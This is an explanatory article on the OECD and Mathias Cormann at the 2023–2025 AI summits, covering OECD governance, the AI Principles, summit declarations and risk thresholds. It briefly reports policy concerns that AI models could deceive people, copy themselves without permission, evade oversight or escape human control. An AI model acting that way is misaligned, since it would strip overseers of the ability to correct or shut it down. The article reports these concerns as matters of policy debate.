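# Mathias Cormann and the OECD at the Bletchley Park, Seoul and Paris AI Summits

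## The OECD, its Secretary-General and the AI summits

The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) is an intergovernmental body based in Paris. Its 38 member countries use it to compare policies, collect data and agree on common standards, most of which are not legally binding. Mathias Cormann, a former Australian finance minister, has been its Secretary-General since June 2021. During his first term, the OECD took part in international summits on artificial intelligence (AI) at Bletchley Park in England in November 2023, in Seoul in May 2024 and in Paris in February 2025. The British government called the first summit to discuss the risks of the most capable AI models. The OECD had adopted its own AI standard more than four years earlier.

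### How the OECD decides

Twenty governments, including the United States, Canada, Britain, France and Germany, signed the OECD's founding treaty in December 1960. Its aims were economic and covered growth, employment, financial stability and trade. At a hearing with Paris city councillors, Lucia Russo, an AI policy analyst at the OECD, traced the organisation's work on AI to a Japanese request in 2016 (transcript in Ville de Paris, *La gouvernance européenne et internationale de l'IA*, 2024).

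The members now come from the Americas, Europe and the Asia-Pacific region, and they include the governments that hosted all three summits. China is not a member. The OECD's *Members and partners* lists it as one of five "Key Partners", along with Brazil, India, Indonesia and South Africa, which join policy discussions. China's absence limits the OECD's role in AI, because most of the leading developers are in the United States and China, and only the United States has a vote. The European Commission can speak, propose texts and suggest changes almost as a member would, but it has no vote.

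The Council holds power in the OECD. Each member has an ambassador on it, and it meets once a year at the level of ministers. Under the OECD's *Text of the Convention on the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development* (1960), all acts of the organisation derive from the Council, which acts by mutual agreement of all the members. Each member has one vote, so any of them can block a text. A government that dislikes a proposal can also abstain, which lets the text pass but exempts that government from it. Members that object usually abstain and seldom vote against, according to *The Legal Effects of the OECD Commentary as a Non Binding Recommendation* (2003). Committees and other expert bodies below the Council do most of the drafting. The OECD's *Organisational structure* counts more than 300 of them, supported by a Secretariat of over 3,500 staff.

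The Council's two main instruments are Decisions and Recommendations. Decisions are rare and bind every member that did not abstain, but only once the member has completed its own constitutional procedures. Recommendations are not binding, but the OECD's legal directorate describes them as political commitments, with an expectation that adhering governments "will do their best". The OECD's central AI standard is a Recommendation.

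The OECD has no sanctions to enforce even a Decision, according to Instituto Talanoa's *Enhancing Brazil's environmental regulatory effectiveness* (2023), a Brazilian study of how OECD instruments work in practice. The organisation relies instead on peer pressure. It publishes comparisons, and governments that do badly are expected to explain why. It has begun to do this for AI, with an index on the OECD.AI website of countries' progress in implementing the AI Recommendation. It is hard to know how much a poor score influences a government, and the effect presumably depends on whether people in that country notice.

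### What a Secretary-General can and cannot do

The Convention gives the Secretary-General fairly modest powers. He chairs the Council when ambassadors meet, may put proposals to it or to any other OECD body, appoints staff under plans the Council approves, and presents the annual budget for its approval. He answers to the Council as a whole, and the Convention forbids him to seek or take instructions from any single government.

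As Secretary-General, Cormann cannot adopt a standard or commit a member to anything. If he tells a summit that governments should test AI models before release, his statement does not commit any government to doing so. He does have a platform, a large research staff and the right to propose ideas to the Council.

Cormann's speeches are therefore difficult to use as evidence of his own views. Some passages restate what members have already agreed. Others draw on the Secretariat's analysis, which members may not share; OECD publications routinely carry a notice that the opinions in them do not necessarily reflect the official views of member countries. His personal emphasis also shows in what he puts first, repeats or leaves out. Readers can distinguish these by comparing a remark with the agreed texts. A call for "trustworthy AI" repeats the language of the 2019 standard, so it reveals little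 about him. A proposal that appears in no Council text is more likely to come from him or his staff.

Cormann grew up in the German-speaking part of Belgium, moved to Australia in 1996 and became a senator for Western Australia. AP's *Mathias Cormann chosen as OECD head despite climate concerns* describes him as Australia's longest-serving finance minister, in office from 2013 to 2020. The OECD Council appointed him in March 2021 from ten nominees, according to the OECD's *Selection process*, and he took office on 1 June 2021. His second and final five-year term began on 1 June 2026.

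The OECD (2025) announced in July 2025, five months after the Paris summit, that members had agreed on that second term by consensus. During all three summits, then, Cormann still needed the goodwill of every member government if he wanted to stay. We can only guess whether this made him more cautious about AI, but it is a reason not to expect a Secretary-General to take public positions that go far beyond those of his members.

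Cormann's official OECD biography, *Secretary-General*, includes AI among five priorities for his time in office, with the aim of seizing "all the opportunities" of digital transformation and AI while managing their risks and disruptions. The placing of opportunity before risk is weak evidence of Cormann's own views, because the biography presents the priorities as ones he pursues with OECD members, who had paired innovation with trust in the same way two years before he arrived.

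### The OECD AI Principles

The OECD's *Recommendation of the Council on Artificial Intelligence* (2019), usually known as the OECD AI Principles, was the first intergovernmental standard on AI. In May 2018 the OECD's digital policy committee agreed to convene an expert group, which grew to more than 50 people from governments, companies, trade unions, universities and civil society. The group met four times between September 2018 and February 2019. The committee used the group's work to prepare a draft, which it approved in March, and ministers adopted the Recommendation on 22 May 2019. A month later the G20 leaders welcomed a set of principles drawn from it, which brought the ideas to China and other large economies outside the OECD.

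The text has two halves. Five principles concern everyone with a stake in AI, above all the organisations and people that build, deploy or operate it:

- inclusive growth, sustainable development and well-being
- respect for human rights, democratic values and the rule of law, which takes in fairness and privacy
- transparency and explainability
- robustness, security and safety
- accountability

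The other five are recommendations that governments invest in AI research, help build the data and computing infrastructure that AI needs, keep their rules flexible and compatible with those of other countries, prepare workers for change, and cooperate internationally.

The Principles address AI safety mainly in their fourth item, under which AI systems should function appropriately throughout their lives, in normal use and under foreseeable misuse or other adverse conditions, and should not pose "unreasonable" safety or security risks. The text does not set a threshold for unreasonable risk, prescribe a test or name an examiner. These omissions are normal for a standard of this kind and are probably why so many governments could sign up to it, but they also allow both a developer and its critics to claim that the principle supports them.

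Ministers revised the Principles on 3 May 2024. The OECD (2024) gave the arrival of general-purpose and generative AI as the reason, and counted 47 adherents, made up of its 38 members, eight other countries and the EU. The change that bears most directly on safety is a new provision that people should be able to override, repair or safely decommission a system if it risks causing undue harm or shows "undesired behaviour". The revision also covered disinformation and misuse, whether deliberate or not. It moved risk management under accountability and expanded it, saying that the organisations involved should manage risk at every phase of a system's life. Much of this is qualified. Override mechanisms should exist "as appropriate", and mechanisms to protect the integrity of information only "where technically feasible".

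The revision also called more strongly for interoperability, which means making different countries' rules compatible enough that one set of practices can satisfy several of them. A month earlier, two senior OECD officials had warned in a slide presentation, *AI Governance and the Role of the OECD* (Sheehan and Perset, 2024), that diverging national frameworks bring legal complexity and high costs for businesses. Compatible rules could also improve safety, since a company that has to fill in a dozen different risk assessments may do none of them well. But countries could also converge on weak rules.

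The timetable for updating the Principles is slow. The first full review came five years after adoption, and the responsible committee has until May 2029 to deliver the next. The 2019 text was three and a half years old when OpenAI released ChatGPT, the chatbot that made generative AI familiar to the public. The Council can act sooner if members want it to, and has done so once, to revise the definition of AI.

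### What counts as an AI system

On 8 November 2023 the Council replaced the definition of an AI system in the 2019 text. Under the new definition, an AI system is a machine-based system that works out from the input it receives how to produce content, predictions, decisions, recommendations or other results capable of affecting the physical world or a virtual one. Its objectives may be explicit or implicit. AI systems differ in how autonomous they are and how much they adapt after deployment.

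The word "content" made it clear that the definition covers generative AI, and a mention of adaptation after deployment recognised that some systems keep changing once they are in use. The most interesting change concerned objectives. The 2019 version referred to human-defined objectives, but Russo told the Paris councillors that this no longer worked because some systems were becoming more autonomous and their objectives could diverge from what their programmers had in mind. With this change, a worry familiar from AI safety research entered a legal definition. The old wording suited a chess program, which pursues a goal that somebody wrote down, better than a chatbot, which picks up patterns of behaviour that nobody specified from enormous amounts of text.

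The European Union's AI Act of 2024 wrote a version of the OECD's definition of AI into law across 27 countries. The European Commission's first draft, in 2021, had defined AI by a list of programming techniques. The final law replaced the list with the OECD's wording, almost phrase for phrase, and folded autonomy and adaptiveness into the main sentence. Unlike the OECD's Recommendation, the Act is binding and carries fines, and its definition determines which products it covers. EU negotiators were settling their text in the autumn of 2023, which probably explains why the OECD did not wait for its five-year review. Russo added that the Council of Europe, a separate human rights organisation, uses the same definition in its AI convention.

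The definition is broad enough to cover both an email spam filter and the largest language model, and the Principles have no separate tier for the most powerful systems. The summits, by contrast, began by focusing on those systems.

### Frontier AI and the three summits

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. The British government popularised the term in 2023, using it for models that can perform a wide variety of tasks and that match or exceed the abilities of the most advanced models at the time. The set of models it covers keeps changing, and one that was at the frontier during the Bletchley Park summit had fallen well behind by the Paris summit. This relative definition suits a discussion of new dangers because people understand the abilities of the newest models least. It is less convenient for lawyers, who would want to know which models it covers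 on any given day.

The United Kingdom hosted the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park on 1 and 2 November 2023. The UK Government's *AI Safety Summit* (2023) announced a meeting of governments, leading AI companies, civil society groups and research experts. Its purpose was to reach a shared understanding of the risks from frontier AI and to start international work on them. The organisers were mainly concerned that people would misuse frontier models, for instance in biological or cyber attacks, and that humans might lose control of them.

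South Korea and the United Kingdom hosted the AI Seoul Summit on 21 and 22 May 2024. This smaller follow-up treated innovation, inclusivity and safety as equal aims. France hosted the AI Action Summit in Paris on 10 and 11 February 2025, with India as co-chair. The title no longer included the word "safety", and the programme had five themes: AI in the public interest, the future of work, innovation and culture, trust, and global governance. Russo had told the councillors five months earlier that measuring AI's environmental impact was also very high on the French agenda.

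The OECD's own committees, rather than the summits, initiated both the new definition and the 2024 revision of the Principles. The committees approved the definition on 16 October 2023, more than two weeks before the Bletchley Park summit, and the Council adopted it six days after the summit. Ministers revised the Principles less than three weeks before the Seoul summit, but the revision grew out of the five-year review that the 2019 text required.

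The summits had no founding treaty or permanent staff. Each host chose the guests and the agenda, and the summit declarations, like OECD Recommendations, were not legally binding. The shift in agenda mattered a good deal to the OECD. Bletchley Park focused on the extreme risks of a handful of models, a subject on which an organisation of economists and policy analysts had no obvious claim to lead. By Paris, the hosts were asking about jobs, innovation and how to measure AI's effects, which are subjects that whole OECD directorates work on.

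## The OECD at the Bletchley Park and Seoul summits

The OECD attended both summits, but few public records show what it did at either. A Korean newspaper names Cormann among the participants in the leaders' session in Seoul. No source has surfaced that places him at Bletchley Park or that gives the text or a summary of any remarks he made at either summit. His fullest available text on AI from the months between Seoul and Paris is a speech he gave in Belgrade in December 2024. In it he described the OECD's part in the summits, but the speech does not show whether he spoke at them or what he said.

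### Bletchley Park

The UK Government listed the OECD among seven multilateral organisations due to attend the Bletchley Park summit, including the United Nations and the Council of Europe. The list gives only the names of organisations, so the OECD's delegate could have been Cormann, a deputy or a member of the AI staff. On 1 November the participants split into eight roundtables. The chairs' notes in the UK government's *AI Safety Summit 2023* (2023) do not attribute points to speakers, so they do not show who represented the OECD either. None of the eight chairs came from the OECD.

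The OECD also seems to have had no role in the summit's most practical agreement. On 2 November a smaller group of leaders and companies backed government testing of new AI models before release. The UK government's *Safety Testing* (2023) lists ten countries, the EU and the main AI developers as participants. AI safety institutes, government-backed bodies that test advanced models and study their risks, would do much of the testing. Britain launched the first one at the summit.

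All 28 countries present, including the United States and China, had agreed the Bletchley Declaration with the EU the day before. They accepted that frontier models could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm", either through misuse or because the models do not act as humans intend. The UK government's *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023) commits the governments to identifying the risks they share, building a common scientific understanding of them, and developing policies to address them. These policies include evaluation metrics and tools for safety testing, though each country could take its own approach. The governments also resolved to support an international research network on frontier AI safety and to meet again in 2024. The declaration does not restrict any model or require companies to do anything.

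In the declaration, the governments promised four times to work through or with "existing international fora and other relevant initiatives", but the only one they named was the series of future summits. Twelve of the 28 countries, including China and India, were not OECD members and may have seen little reason to send the work to an organisation in which they had no vote. That is a guess, but it is consistent with the texts from Seoul.

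According to the UK government's *Chair's Summary of the AI Safety Summit 2023, Bletchley Park* (2023), participants welcomed the contributions to the evidence on AI from the OECD's Expert Group on AI Futures, which studies possible benefits and risks of future systems, and its AI Policy Observatory, a website that collects national policies and data. Britain and others described the OECD's role in providing evidence and policy guidance as "vital", and countries welcomed the coming review of the OECD AI Principles. Rebecca Finlay, who chaired the roundtable on national policy, said in Partnership on AI's *UK AI Safety Summit* that she was "heartened" by the commitment to multilateral processes such as the G7 and the OECD.

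This is of limited significance, because the chair's summary praises many organisations, including UNESCO, the Council of Europe and several technical standards bodies, and neither cites an OECD finding nor gives the OECD a task. It also records some ideas well outside the OECD's usual work. Multiple participants thought that companies' voluntary commitments would eventually need a legal or regulatory footing, and some suggested that developers might have to prove certain models safe before deploying them.

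### The scientific report

The 2 November discussions also produced a plan for a "State of the Science" report on frontier AI. The British government commissioned Yoshua Bengio, a Turing Award-winning computer scientist, to lead it. Academics would write it, and an Expert Advisory Panel with representatives from the participating countries would advise them. The interim version came out in time for the Seoul summit, and the full version, titled the International AI Safety Report, came out shortly before the Paris summit.

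The 2025 edition lists Jerry Sheehan, who headed the OECD's science, technology and innovation directorate, as the OECD's representative on the panel. He may have joined after Seoul, since the summit programme in the UK government's *AI Seoul Summit* (2024) lists only 30 countries, the EU and the UN as participants in the report. The OECD could advise on the report through its panel seat, but Bengio's team wrote it.

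On 14 November 2024, Bengio and Benjamin Prud'homme, a colleague at the Montreal research institute Mila, also presented the draft to the OECD's Expert Group on AI Futures. The draft divided the risks of general-purpose AI into malicious use, malfunctions and systemic risks, according to the OECD's meeting summary (2025). It found that technical methods can reduce these risks but all have limitations. Experts disagreed about some of the risks, mainly because they differed on how fast AI would improve.

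The OECD's experts liked the report and discussed how to get such findings into policy. They saw a need for separate reports on the science of advanced AI and on the policies that should follow from it. That split would suit the OECD, which has far more experience comparing policies than evaluating models.

### Seoul

South Korea's president, Yoon Suk Yeol, and the British prime minister, Rishi Sunak, co-chaired the online leaders' session on 21 May 2024. Asia Business Daily's *President Yoon* lists Cormann among the participants, along with the UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, and the US vice-president, Kamala Harris. The Asia Pacific Foundation of Canada also records that the heads of the UN and the OECD attended, and the Prime Minister of Canada lists the OECD among those present.

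It is less clear whether Cormann spoke. The session lasted 102 minutes, according to the times in the Ministry of Foreign Affairs of Japan's *Prime Minister Kishida's Participation in the AI Seoul Summit Leaders' Session*. The organisers had planned to ask only "a limited number of participants" to report on the commitments made at Bletchley Park. Some leaders, including Japan's, took part by video message. The United Nations published Guterres's contribution as *Secretary-General's remarks to the AI Seoul Summit* (2024), but nothing similar has surfaced for Cormann. He may have spoken briefly, sent a message or only listened.

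Ministers met in person in Seoul the next day. The participants list in the UK government's *AI Seoul Summit* (2024) includes only three multilateral organisations, the OECD, the UN and the European Commission, and does not show who attended which session. An OECD official may therefore have attended the ministers' meeting.

Yoon wanted a wider agenda than the one at Bletchley Park, and the leaders adopted safety, innovation and inclusivity as linked goals. His office boasted that the AI summits were now the only gathering of leaders to discuss AI governance as a whole. One of the two ministerial sessions covered topics such as energy use, labour markets and disinformation. The OECD had much more to offer on these than on testing frontier models, but the wider agenda also overlapped with work the OECD and other organisations were already doing.

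In one of the two main texts from Seoul, the UK government's *Seoul Declaration for safe, innovative and inclusive AI* (2024), leaders promised to engage with the OECD and several other bodies, and welcomed the OECD's "recently updated" AI Principles. They also supported putting into practice the Hiroshima Code of Conduct, the G7's voluntary code for organisations that develop advanced AI. The other main text, the AI Seoul Summit's longer *Seoul Ministerial Statement for Advancing AI Safety, Innovation and Inclusivity* (2024), does not mention the OECD.

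| Text | Countries, besides the EU | OECD members among them | Reference to the OECD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Declaration | 28 | 16 | None |
| Seoul Declaration | 10 | 9 | Named; updated AI Principles welcomed |
| Seoul Ministerial Statement | 27 | 17 | None |

Singapore was the only non-OECD country that backed the Seoul Declaration, so the leaders easily agreed to praise the OECD. At least ten non-members backed each of the two texts that do not mention it. Three texts are a small sample, however, and the ministers may simply have been less interested in listing institutions, since they said they wanted to focus on "actionable items".

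The ministers went into more detail on frontier risks than the leaders did. They recognised that a model could help non-state actors obtain chemical or biological weapons, or could evade human oversight, for instance by deceiving people or copying itself without permission. They expected AI safety institutes to share evaluation data and work together on testing guidelines. They also planned to identify thresholds at which risks become severe, and the OECD then surveyed experts on this question.

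### The merger with GPAI

In July 2024, six weeks after the Seoul summit, the OECD and the Global Partnership on AI (GPAI) announced an "integrated partnership" in New Delhi, which gave the OECD a new way to work with non-members. GPAI was a group of governments that had run its own AI policy projects since 2020. The partnership would combine the two organisations' AI work and keep the GPAI name. It brings together all OECD members and all GPAI countries, as ministers recalled in their Belgrade declaration, published that December (GPAI, 2024). It has 44 members, six more than the OECD, according to the Council record (GPAI, 2025).

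India and Serbia, which hosted the Belgrade summit, are among the six. All six take part in the partnership on an "equal footing" with OECD members, which non-members cannot do in the OECD Council. However, the partnership bases its work on the OECD AI Principles, so newcomers work from a main standard that OECD members negotiated. China, which attended both the Bletchley Park and Seoul summits, has not joined.

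### Cormann in Belgrade

Cormann spoke at the opening of the GPAI summit on 3 December 2024. He shared a 20-minute slot with Serbia's prime minister and the president of its parliament, according to the agenda in the OECD's *Official Opening of the Ministerial Summit* (2024). The text of his speech in the OECD's *Global Partnership on Artificial Intelligence Summit* (2024) is marked "check against delivery", so he may have said something slightly different.

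He began with the benefits, which he called "exciting and enormous". He said AI could raise productivity and growth, speed up research, improve health care and education, help people make better decisions and support work on the climate. He then listed the risks as ethical concerns, disruption of labour markets, "potential security threats", loss of privacy, weak competition that could widen inequality, and the energy that large models consume. He said governments should manage these risks together, "ideally in a globally well-coordinated and coherent way".

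In the OECD's text, Cormann spoke of policy and regulatory "best practice" and of making national policies interoperable. Both fit the OECD's usual method, in which each country keeps its own laws. The text contains no call for a robust global legal framework, although *Responsibility for safe and sustainable management of AI*, a report in the Vietnamese newspaper Nhan Dan, attributes one to him.

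Cormann set out four priorities for the partnership:

- **National AI policies.** The partnership would write a toolkit to help governments apply the OECD AI Principles, with advice for different regions and levels of readiness. Cormann counted more than 50 national strategies and government-wide initiatives in 2024, up from a handful of strategies in 2016.
- **Measurement.** An OECD AI Index would compare countries on investment, patents, skills and computing infrastructure, and a separate database would track public cloud computing resources.
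- **AI safety.** The partnership would develop a common framework for reporting AI incidents and hazards, meaning events in which AI causes harm or could plausibly do so.
- **Environmental impact.** It would help develop a technical standard for measuring AI's footprint.

On safety, Cormann talked mostly about digital security, first how AI can improve it and then how AI can threaten it. As a remedy, he proposed incident reporting, which helps governments learn from failures and near misses. It is much less useful against unprecedented dangers, the kind that worried many people at Bletchley Park.

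### Did the summits use the OECD's analysis?

According to the OECD's text of the speech, Cormann also told the Belgrade audience that the organisation was supplying "analysis in support of the AI Summits", naming the British, Korean and French summits. Some evidence supports this. The British chair credited the Observatory and the AI Futures group with adding to the evidence on AI, and the leaders in Seoul welcomed the revised Principles. Japan's prime minister, Fumio Kishida, told the Seoul session that earlier that month, at the OECD's ministerial meeting, he had launched a group of countries supporting the Hiroshima process.

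Most of this recognises work that the OECD was already doing for its members or for the G7, and the Principles are an agreed standard rather than analysis. The summits had other sources for analysis of frontier risks. Britain published its own discussion paper a week before Bletchley Park, and ministers in Seoul drew on Bengio's interim report. Neither the declarations nor the British chair's summary cites an OECD study as the basis for a decision. OECD staff may well have briefed governments privately, as they often do. On the public record, though, "in support of" overstates the OECD's contribution to the first two summits.

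### The risks Cormann left out

In his Belgrade speech, Cormann did not mention loss of human control over AI, or the use of AI to make biological or chemical weapons. The phrase "potential security threats" could cover weapons, but his only examples of security concerned digital systems. Participants in a Bletchley Park roundtable on loss of control had thought that existing models posed no existential risk, but that the evidence could not rule one out for future models. They had also raised the possibility of pausing some frontier development.

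The OECD knew these arguments well. Its AI Futures group, whose co-chairs include the AI safety researcher Stuart Russell, had identified 38 potential risks and 21 potential benefits by June 2024. At a meeting that month, several members wanted separate work on artificial general intelligence, including the danger that people would struggle to keep control of it. Others objected that the subject already got too much attention and that large technology companies promoted it to attract funding, according to the OECD (2024). In November the group heard proposals for GPAI projects on AI agents, on "red lines" in high-risk industries and on making AI safe by design. None of those topics was among Cormann's four priorities three weeks later.

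Cormann had reasons to avoid discussing loss of control. He was opening a short ceremony for a new partnership, many of whose members were more interested in adopting AI than in restraining it, and the OECD's experts disagreed about the subject. But he could have raised it without going beyond what OECD members had already agreed, because their revised AI Principles provided for overriding or shutting down systems that misbehave. Cormann praised the Principles in Belgrade without mentioning that provision.

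## Cormann at the Paris summit

Cormann's best-documented contribution to any of the three summits is a few sentences that a journalist wrote down in Paris. On 10 February 2025, in a discussion of AI and democracy, he called for a general governance framework for safe AI and said the world was a long way from having one. The next day, the United States and the United Kingdom did not sign the summit's joint statement.

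### The week at the OECD

In a notice to journalists, the OECD said Cormann would speak at a conference on safe and ethical AI at its headquarters on 6 and 7 February, then attend a "High-level Roundtable on Trust" on 10 February and a plenary session with heads of state on 11 February. There is a public account of his remarks only for the roundtable. He may not have given a speech at the plenary, since the OECD said only that he would attend.

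The conference was the first held by the International Association for Safe and Ethical AI. Its president was Stuart Russell, who also co-chairs the OECD's AI Futures group, and its concerns were much closer to Bletchley Park's than to the Paris summit's. Max Tegmark, a physicist at MIT, wanted regulators to inspect the most capable models before release, much as the US Food and Drug Administration does with medicines, according to SCTY's *AI at a Crossroads* (2025), an attendee's account. Bengio argued for tightly constrained AI tools instead of artificial general intelligence. Margaret Mitchell of the AI company Hugging Face said that nobody should develop fully autonomous agents. Benjamin Hilton of the British AI Safety Institute presented a less drastic idea, the safety case, in which a developer has to argue from evidence that a system is safe enough to use.

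The conference closed with a ten-point call to action. The Center for AI Policy, an American advocacy group, noted in *IASEAI '25* (2025) that most of those present already cared about AI safety, and argued that voluntary commitments had proved insufficient. That conclusion is awkward for the host, whose own AI standard is voluntary.

It is hard to tell what Cormann made of any of this. SCTY and ICT4Peace each name many speakers without mentioning him, but attendees often leave a host's welcoming remarks out of such accounts. The association put recordings online, which are the most likely place to find anything he said. Two months earlier, in Belgrade, he had left loss of control out of his list of AI risks. The OECD now hosted speakers who consider it one of the gravest, though that does not mean the organisation shared their view.

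The conference was also not typical of the OECD's events that week. The OECD listed 14 events between 6 and 12 February, on subjects such as schools, privacy, disinformation, the software that firms use to manage workers, and AI's use of energy and water. On 7 February it launched the Hiroshima reporting framework, a questionnaire for AI developers.

### The roundtable on AI and democracy

Mounier (2025), reporting for the French broadcaster France 24, described a discussion in a VIP lounge at the Grand Palais on the afternoon of 10 February. Nighat Dad, a Pakistani lawyer who founded the Digital Rights Foundation, asked whether the participants were talking about the whole world or just the democracies of the Global North. Cormann spoke of the need for "more effective international cooperation on AI" and said, "We need a generalised governance framework to help us develop safe AI." He added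 that "right now, we are a long way from that".

Mounier wrote the article in French and a colleague translated it. Cormann speaks both languages, so his words were translated either once or twice. It would be a mistake to rely heavily on the word "generalised", though the overall meaning is probably reliable.

Dad wanted people from outside the rich democracies to have a say. Mounier wrote that Cormann echoed Dad, but the words Mounier quotes from Cormann are about cooperation and do not mention who takes part in it. Dad's concern also applies to the OECD, most of whose members are rich democracies. The OECD's partnership with GPAI, which brought in India and a few others, partly addresses that concern.

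Meredith Whittaker, the president of the messaging app Signal, said that the industry's large-scale approach to AI was damaging societies and that AI grew out of a business model of surveillance. She cited Salt Typhoon, a Chinese-linked espionage operation against American telecoms companies, and said the hackers had got in through backdoors that the authorities had installed for their own use. On her account, governments had helped to create the danger, so more cooperation between them would not obviously reduce it.

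Latvia's president, Edgars Rinkevics, took the position closest to Cormann's. He said that companies wanted to benefit from AI, that countries' priorities were probably a little different, and that a global agreement was a long way off. His more immediate worries included cyberattacks and the use of AI to meddle in elections. Latvia had dealt with part of this on its own by passing a law that requires labels on AI-generated content.

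Accounts differ on who took part. According to Mounier, OpenAI, Google and Microsoft sent nobody, and Whittaker criticised them for it. But *Reflections on the 2025 AI Action Summit*, by OpenMined, a non-profit whose staff were there, lists Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, on a panel with Cormann, Dad and Whittaker. Knott's *Paris AI Summit summary* includes Smith among the industry figures at the summit but does not show that he joined this discussion. Mounier and OpenMined may be describing two different discussions. OpenMined puts its panel near the start of the day, straight after the opening keynote, and does not mention Rinkevics, while Mounier describes an afternoon meeting. If there were two, Cormann spoke about AI and democracy twice on 10 February, and his remarks on the first occasion are missing. Alternatively, OpenMined may have taken the names from a printed programme.

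### What kind of framework?

In the remarks Mounier quotes, Cormann did not say what sort of framework he meant. The most ambitious version would be a binding treaty. The Council of Europe already has one on AI and human rights, and the OECD has produced treaties in other fields, including its 1997 convention against bribery. A treaty on the safety of advanced AI would need at least the United States and China to join.

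He could also have meant shared standards, such as common principles or technical methods for testing models. But governments already had the OECD AI Principles, so if Cormann had meant principles, he probably would not have told the roundtable that the world was a long way from having them, unless he was thinking of the countries that had not signed up or of how little the others were doing to apply them.

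Cormann most likely meant compatible national rules. He had called for interoperability in Belgrade, according to the OECD's text of his speech, and his staff were working toward the same goal. On the last day of the summit, OECD headquarters hosted *Shaping the Future of AI Governance*, where one panel discussed how outsiders could audit developers' safety frameworks and sought a coordinated global approach to these audits. Five weeks later, the OECD's science and technology director described international standards as a way to make regulation interoperable (*Jerry Sheehan's speech at AI Standards Hub Global Summit*, 2025).

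Cormann could still see a treaty as a distant hope. A Vietnamese newspaper had already reported that in Belgrade he called for a global legal framework, but the OECD's text does not contain that call. Reporters working across languages may have made his position sound more legal than it was, or he may be bolder when he departs from his script. The evidence for the second possibility is two short press reports.

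### The Paris statement and the two refusals

About 60 countries endorsed the AI Action Summit's *Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial Intelligence for People and the Planet* (2025), roughly twice as many as had agreed to either the Bletchley Declaration or the ministers' statement in Seoul. Those endorsing the Paris statement included China and, as New America's *An Inside Look into the Paris AI Summit* points out, South Africa, India, Brazil and Nigeria.

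The signatories promised to ensure that AI is "open, inclusive, transparent, ethical, safe, secure and trustworthy". They praised the two earlier summits for advancing cooperation on safety and "noted" the voluntary commitments made there. In diplomatic language, noting something is much weaker than welcoming or supporting it, and a commentary on eTrade for all described it as just short of ignoring the commitments. The signatories also acknowledged the OECD's work, in a list that included the UN, UNESCO, the African Union, the G7 and the G20. This was a courtesy, much weaker than the Seoul leaders' welcome for the OECD AI Principles.

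The signatories made few practical promises. CSIS's *France's AI Action Summit* highlights a platform and incubator for public-interest AI and a network of observatories to study AI's effects on jobs. The statement contains nothing like a governance framework for safe AI, whether a treaty, a standard or a plan for making national rules compatible, so Cormann's assessment the day before was accurate.

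Britain and the United States did not sign the statement, for nearly opposite reasons. A British government spokesperson said that it lacked practical clarity on global governance and did not do enough to address harder questions of national security. Like the texts of earlier summits, the statement covers only civil uses of AI, so it was unlikely to cover security in depth. Britain had, however, signed the Bletchley Declaration, which had the same limit.

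Vice-President JD Vance's speech on 11 February is the best guide to the American refusal. He compared AI to the steam engine and said that excessive regulation "could kill a transformative industry just as it's taking off", as MLex, a regulatory news service, reported. He argued that innovators have to take risks and that heavy rules deter them. He also objected to foreign governments "tightening the screws" on American technology companies, according to AP, and suspected large companies of asking for safety rules that would protect them from competitors.

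The worry about large companies is partly justified, because a big developer can afford compliance staff that a start-up cannot. Much of the rest of Vance's argument depends on what counts as "excessive" regulation. Nobody in Paris was defending excessive regulation, and Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, promised in her speech to cut red tape. Vance also focused on the burden of rules and offered little guidance on what to do about a model that could cause catastrophic harm, a possibility the United States had accepted at Bletchley Park.

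Compatible rules would meet part of Vance's complaint, since American companies would not have to satisfy a different regime in every market. But he also objected to how burdensome foreign regulation was. This was a particular problem for Cormann because the OECD cannot adopt a standard if the United States votes against it. President Emmanuel Macron, by contrast, called for global rules in his closing speech without needing American consent.

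### Did Paris neglect safety?

DFRLab's *AI Summit emphasizes innovation and competition over trust and safety* (2025) described the Paris summit as a significant change of direction in AI policy, and PauseAI's *India AI Impact Summit 2026* describes governments as already sidelining safety. MLex reported that Fu Ying, a former Chinese vice foreign minister, told Bengio that the International AI Safety Report was "very, very long" and that she had got through only the first 100 of 400 pages in translation.

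Others thought the wider agenda was still too narrow. The free-expression group ARTICLE 19 complained in *In the rush to embrace AI, do not sacrifice human rights* that the summit amplified industry and paid too little attention to how police, welfare and migration authorities use AI.

The organisers never accepted that they had dropped safety. In a background text that IEU Monitoring (2025) reproduced, the French government presented AI as a scientific, economic, cultural, political and civic matter, and therefore one for researchers, businesses and civil society as well as governments. In *Speech by President von der Leyen at the Artificial Intelligence Action Summit*, von der Leyen (2025) said that the earlier summits had laid the groundwork for safety and that it was now time for action. Fairness is also a good argument for the wider agenda, because a country with few computers and no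 frontier developer has more immediate concerns than loss of control and little reason to attend a summit that ignores them.

OpenMined describes a morning session in which Bengio and Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI developer Anthropic, discussed safe and trustworthy AI and the EU's planned code of practice. But the leaders agreed nothing new on the risks of frontier models.

Paris could have widened the agenda without that omission. Ministers in Seoul had discussed jobs, energy and inclusion as well as weapons, deceptive models and a plan to define severe risk. The organisers may have left out detail to get more signatures, which would have been reasonable if the countries where companies build frontier models had signed. China and the United States had both signed at Bletchley Park, but in Paris China signed and the United States did not.

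### Risk thresholds for frontier AI

The OECD's most direct work on frontier safety that week was a session on risk thresholds, held alongside the summit. The OECD and the UK AI Safety Institute, which the British government renamed the AI Security Institute a week later, held it on 7 February at the Institut Polytechnique de Paris. There is no sign that Cormann took part. The panels included people from Google DeepMind, Meta, the EU's AI Office and the OECD's own Nuclear Energy Agency, according to *Thresholds for Frontier AI* (2025). The subject came from the ministers' statement in Seoul, but the Paris statement does not mention thresholds.

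A threshold is a point, fixed in advance, beyond which a developer must take extra precautions. Fixing it in advance is meant to settle the response before a valuable new model is ready and the pressure to release it is highest. *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems* (Schuett, Choi and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes several kinds, listed below with illustrative examples.

| Type | When a system crosses it | Example |
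|---|---|---|
| Risk threshold | The probability and severity of harm exceed a set level | In aviation, a catastrophic failure more often than once in a billion flight-hours |
| Capability threshold | The model has a dangerous ability and the developer lacks adequate safeguards | A model that could help a novice make a biological weapon, with no reliable way to stop it |
| Red line | The model has an unacceptable ability, whatever the safeguards | A model that can replicate itself autonomously |
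| Training compute threshold | Training used more than a set amount of computation | 10²⁵ operations, in the EU AI Act |

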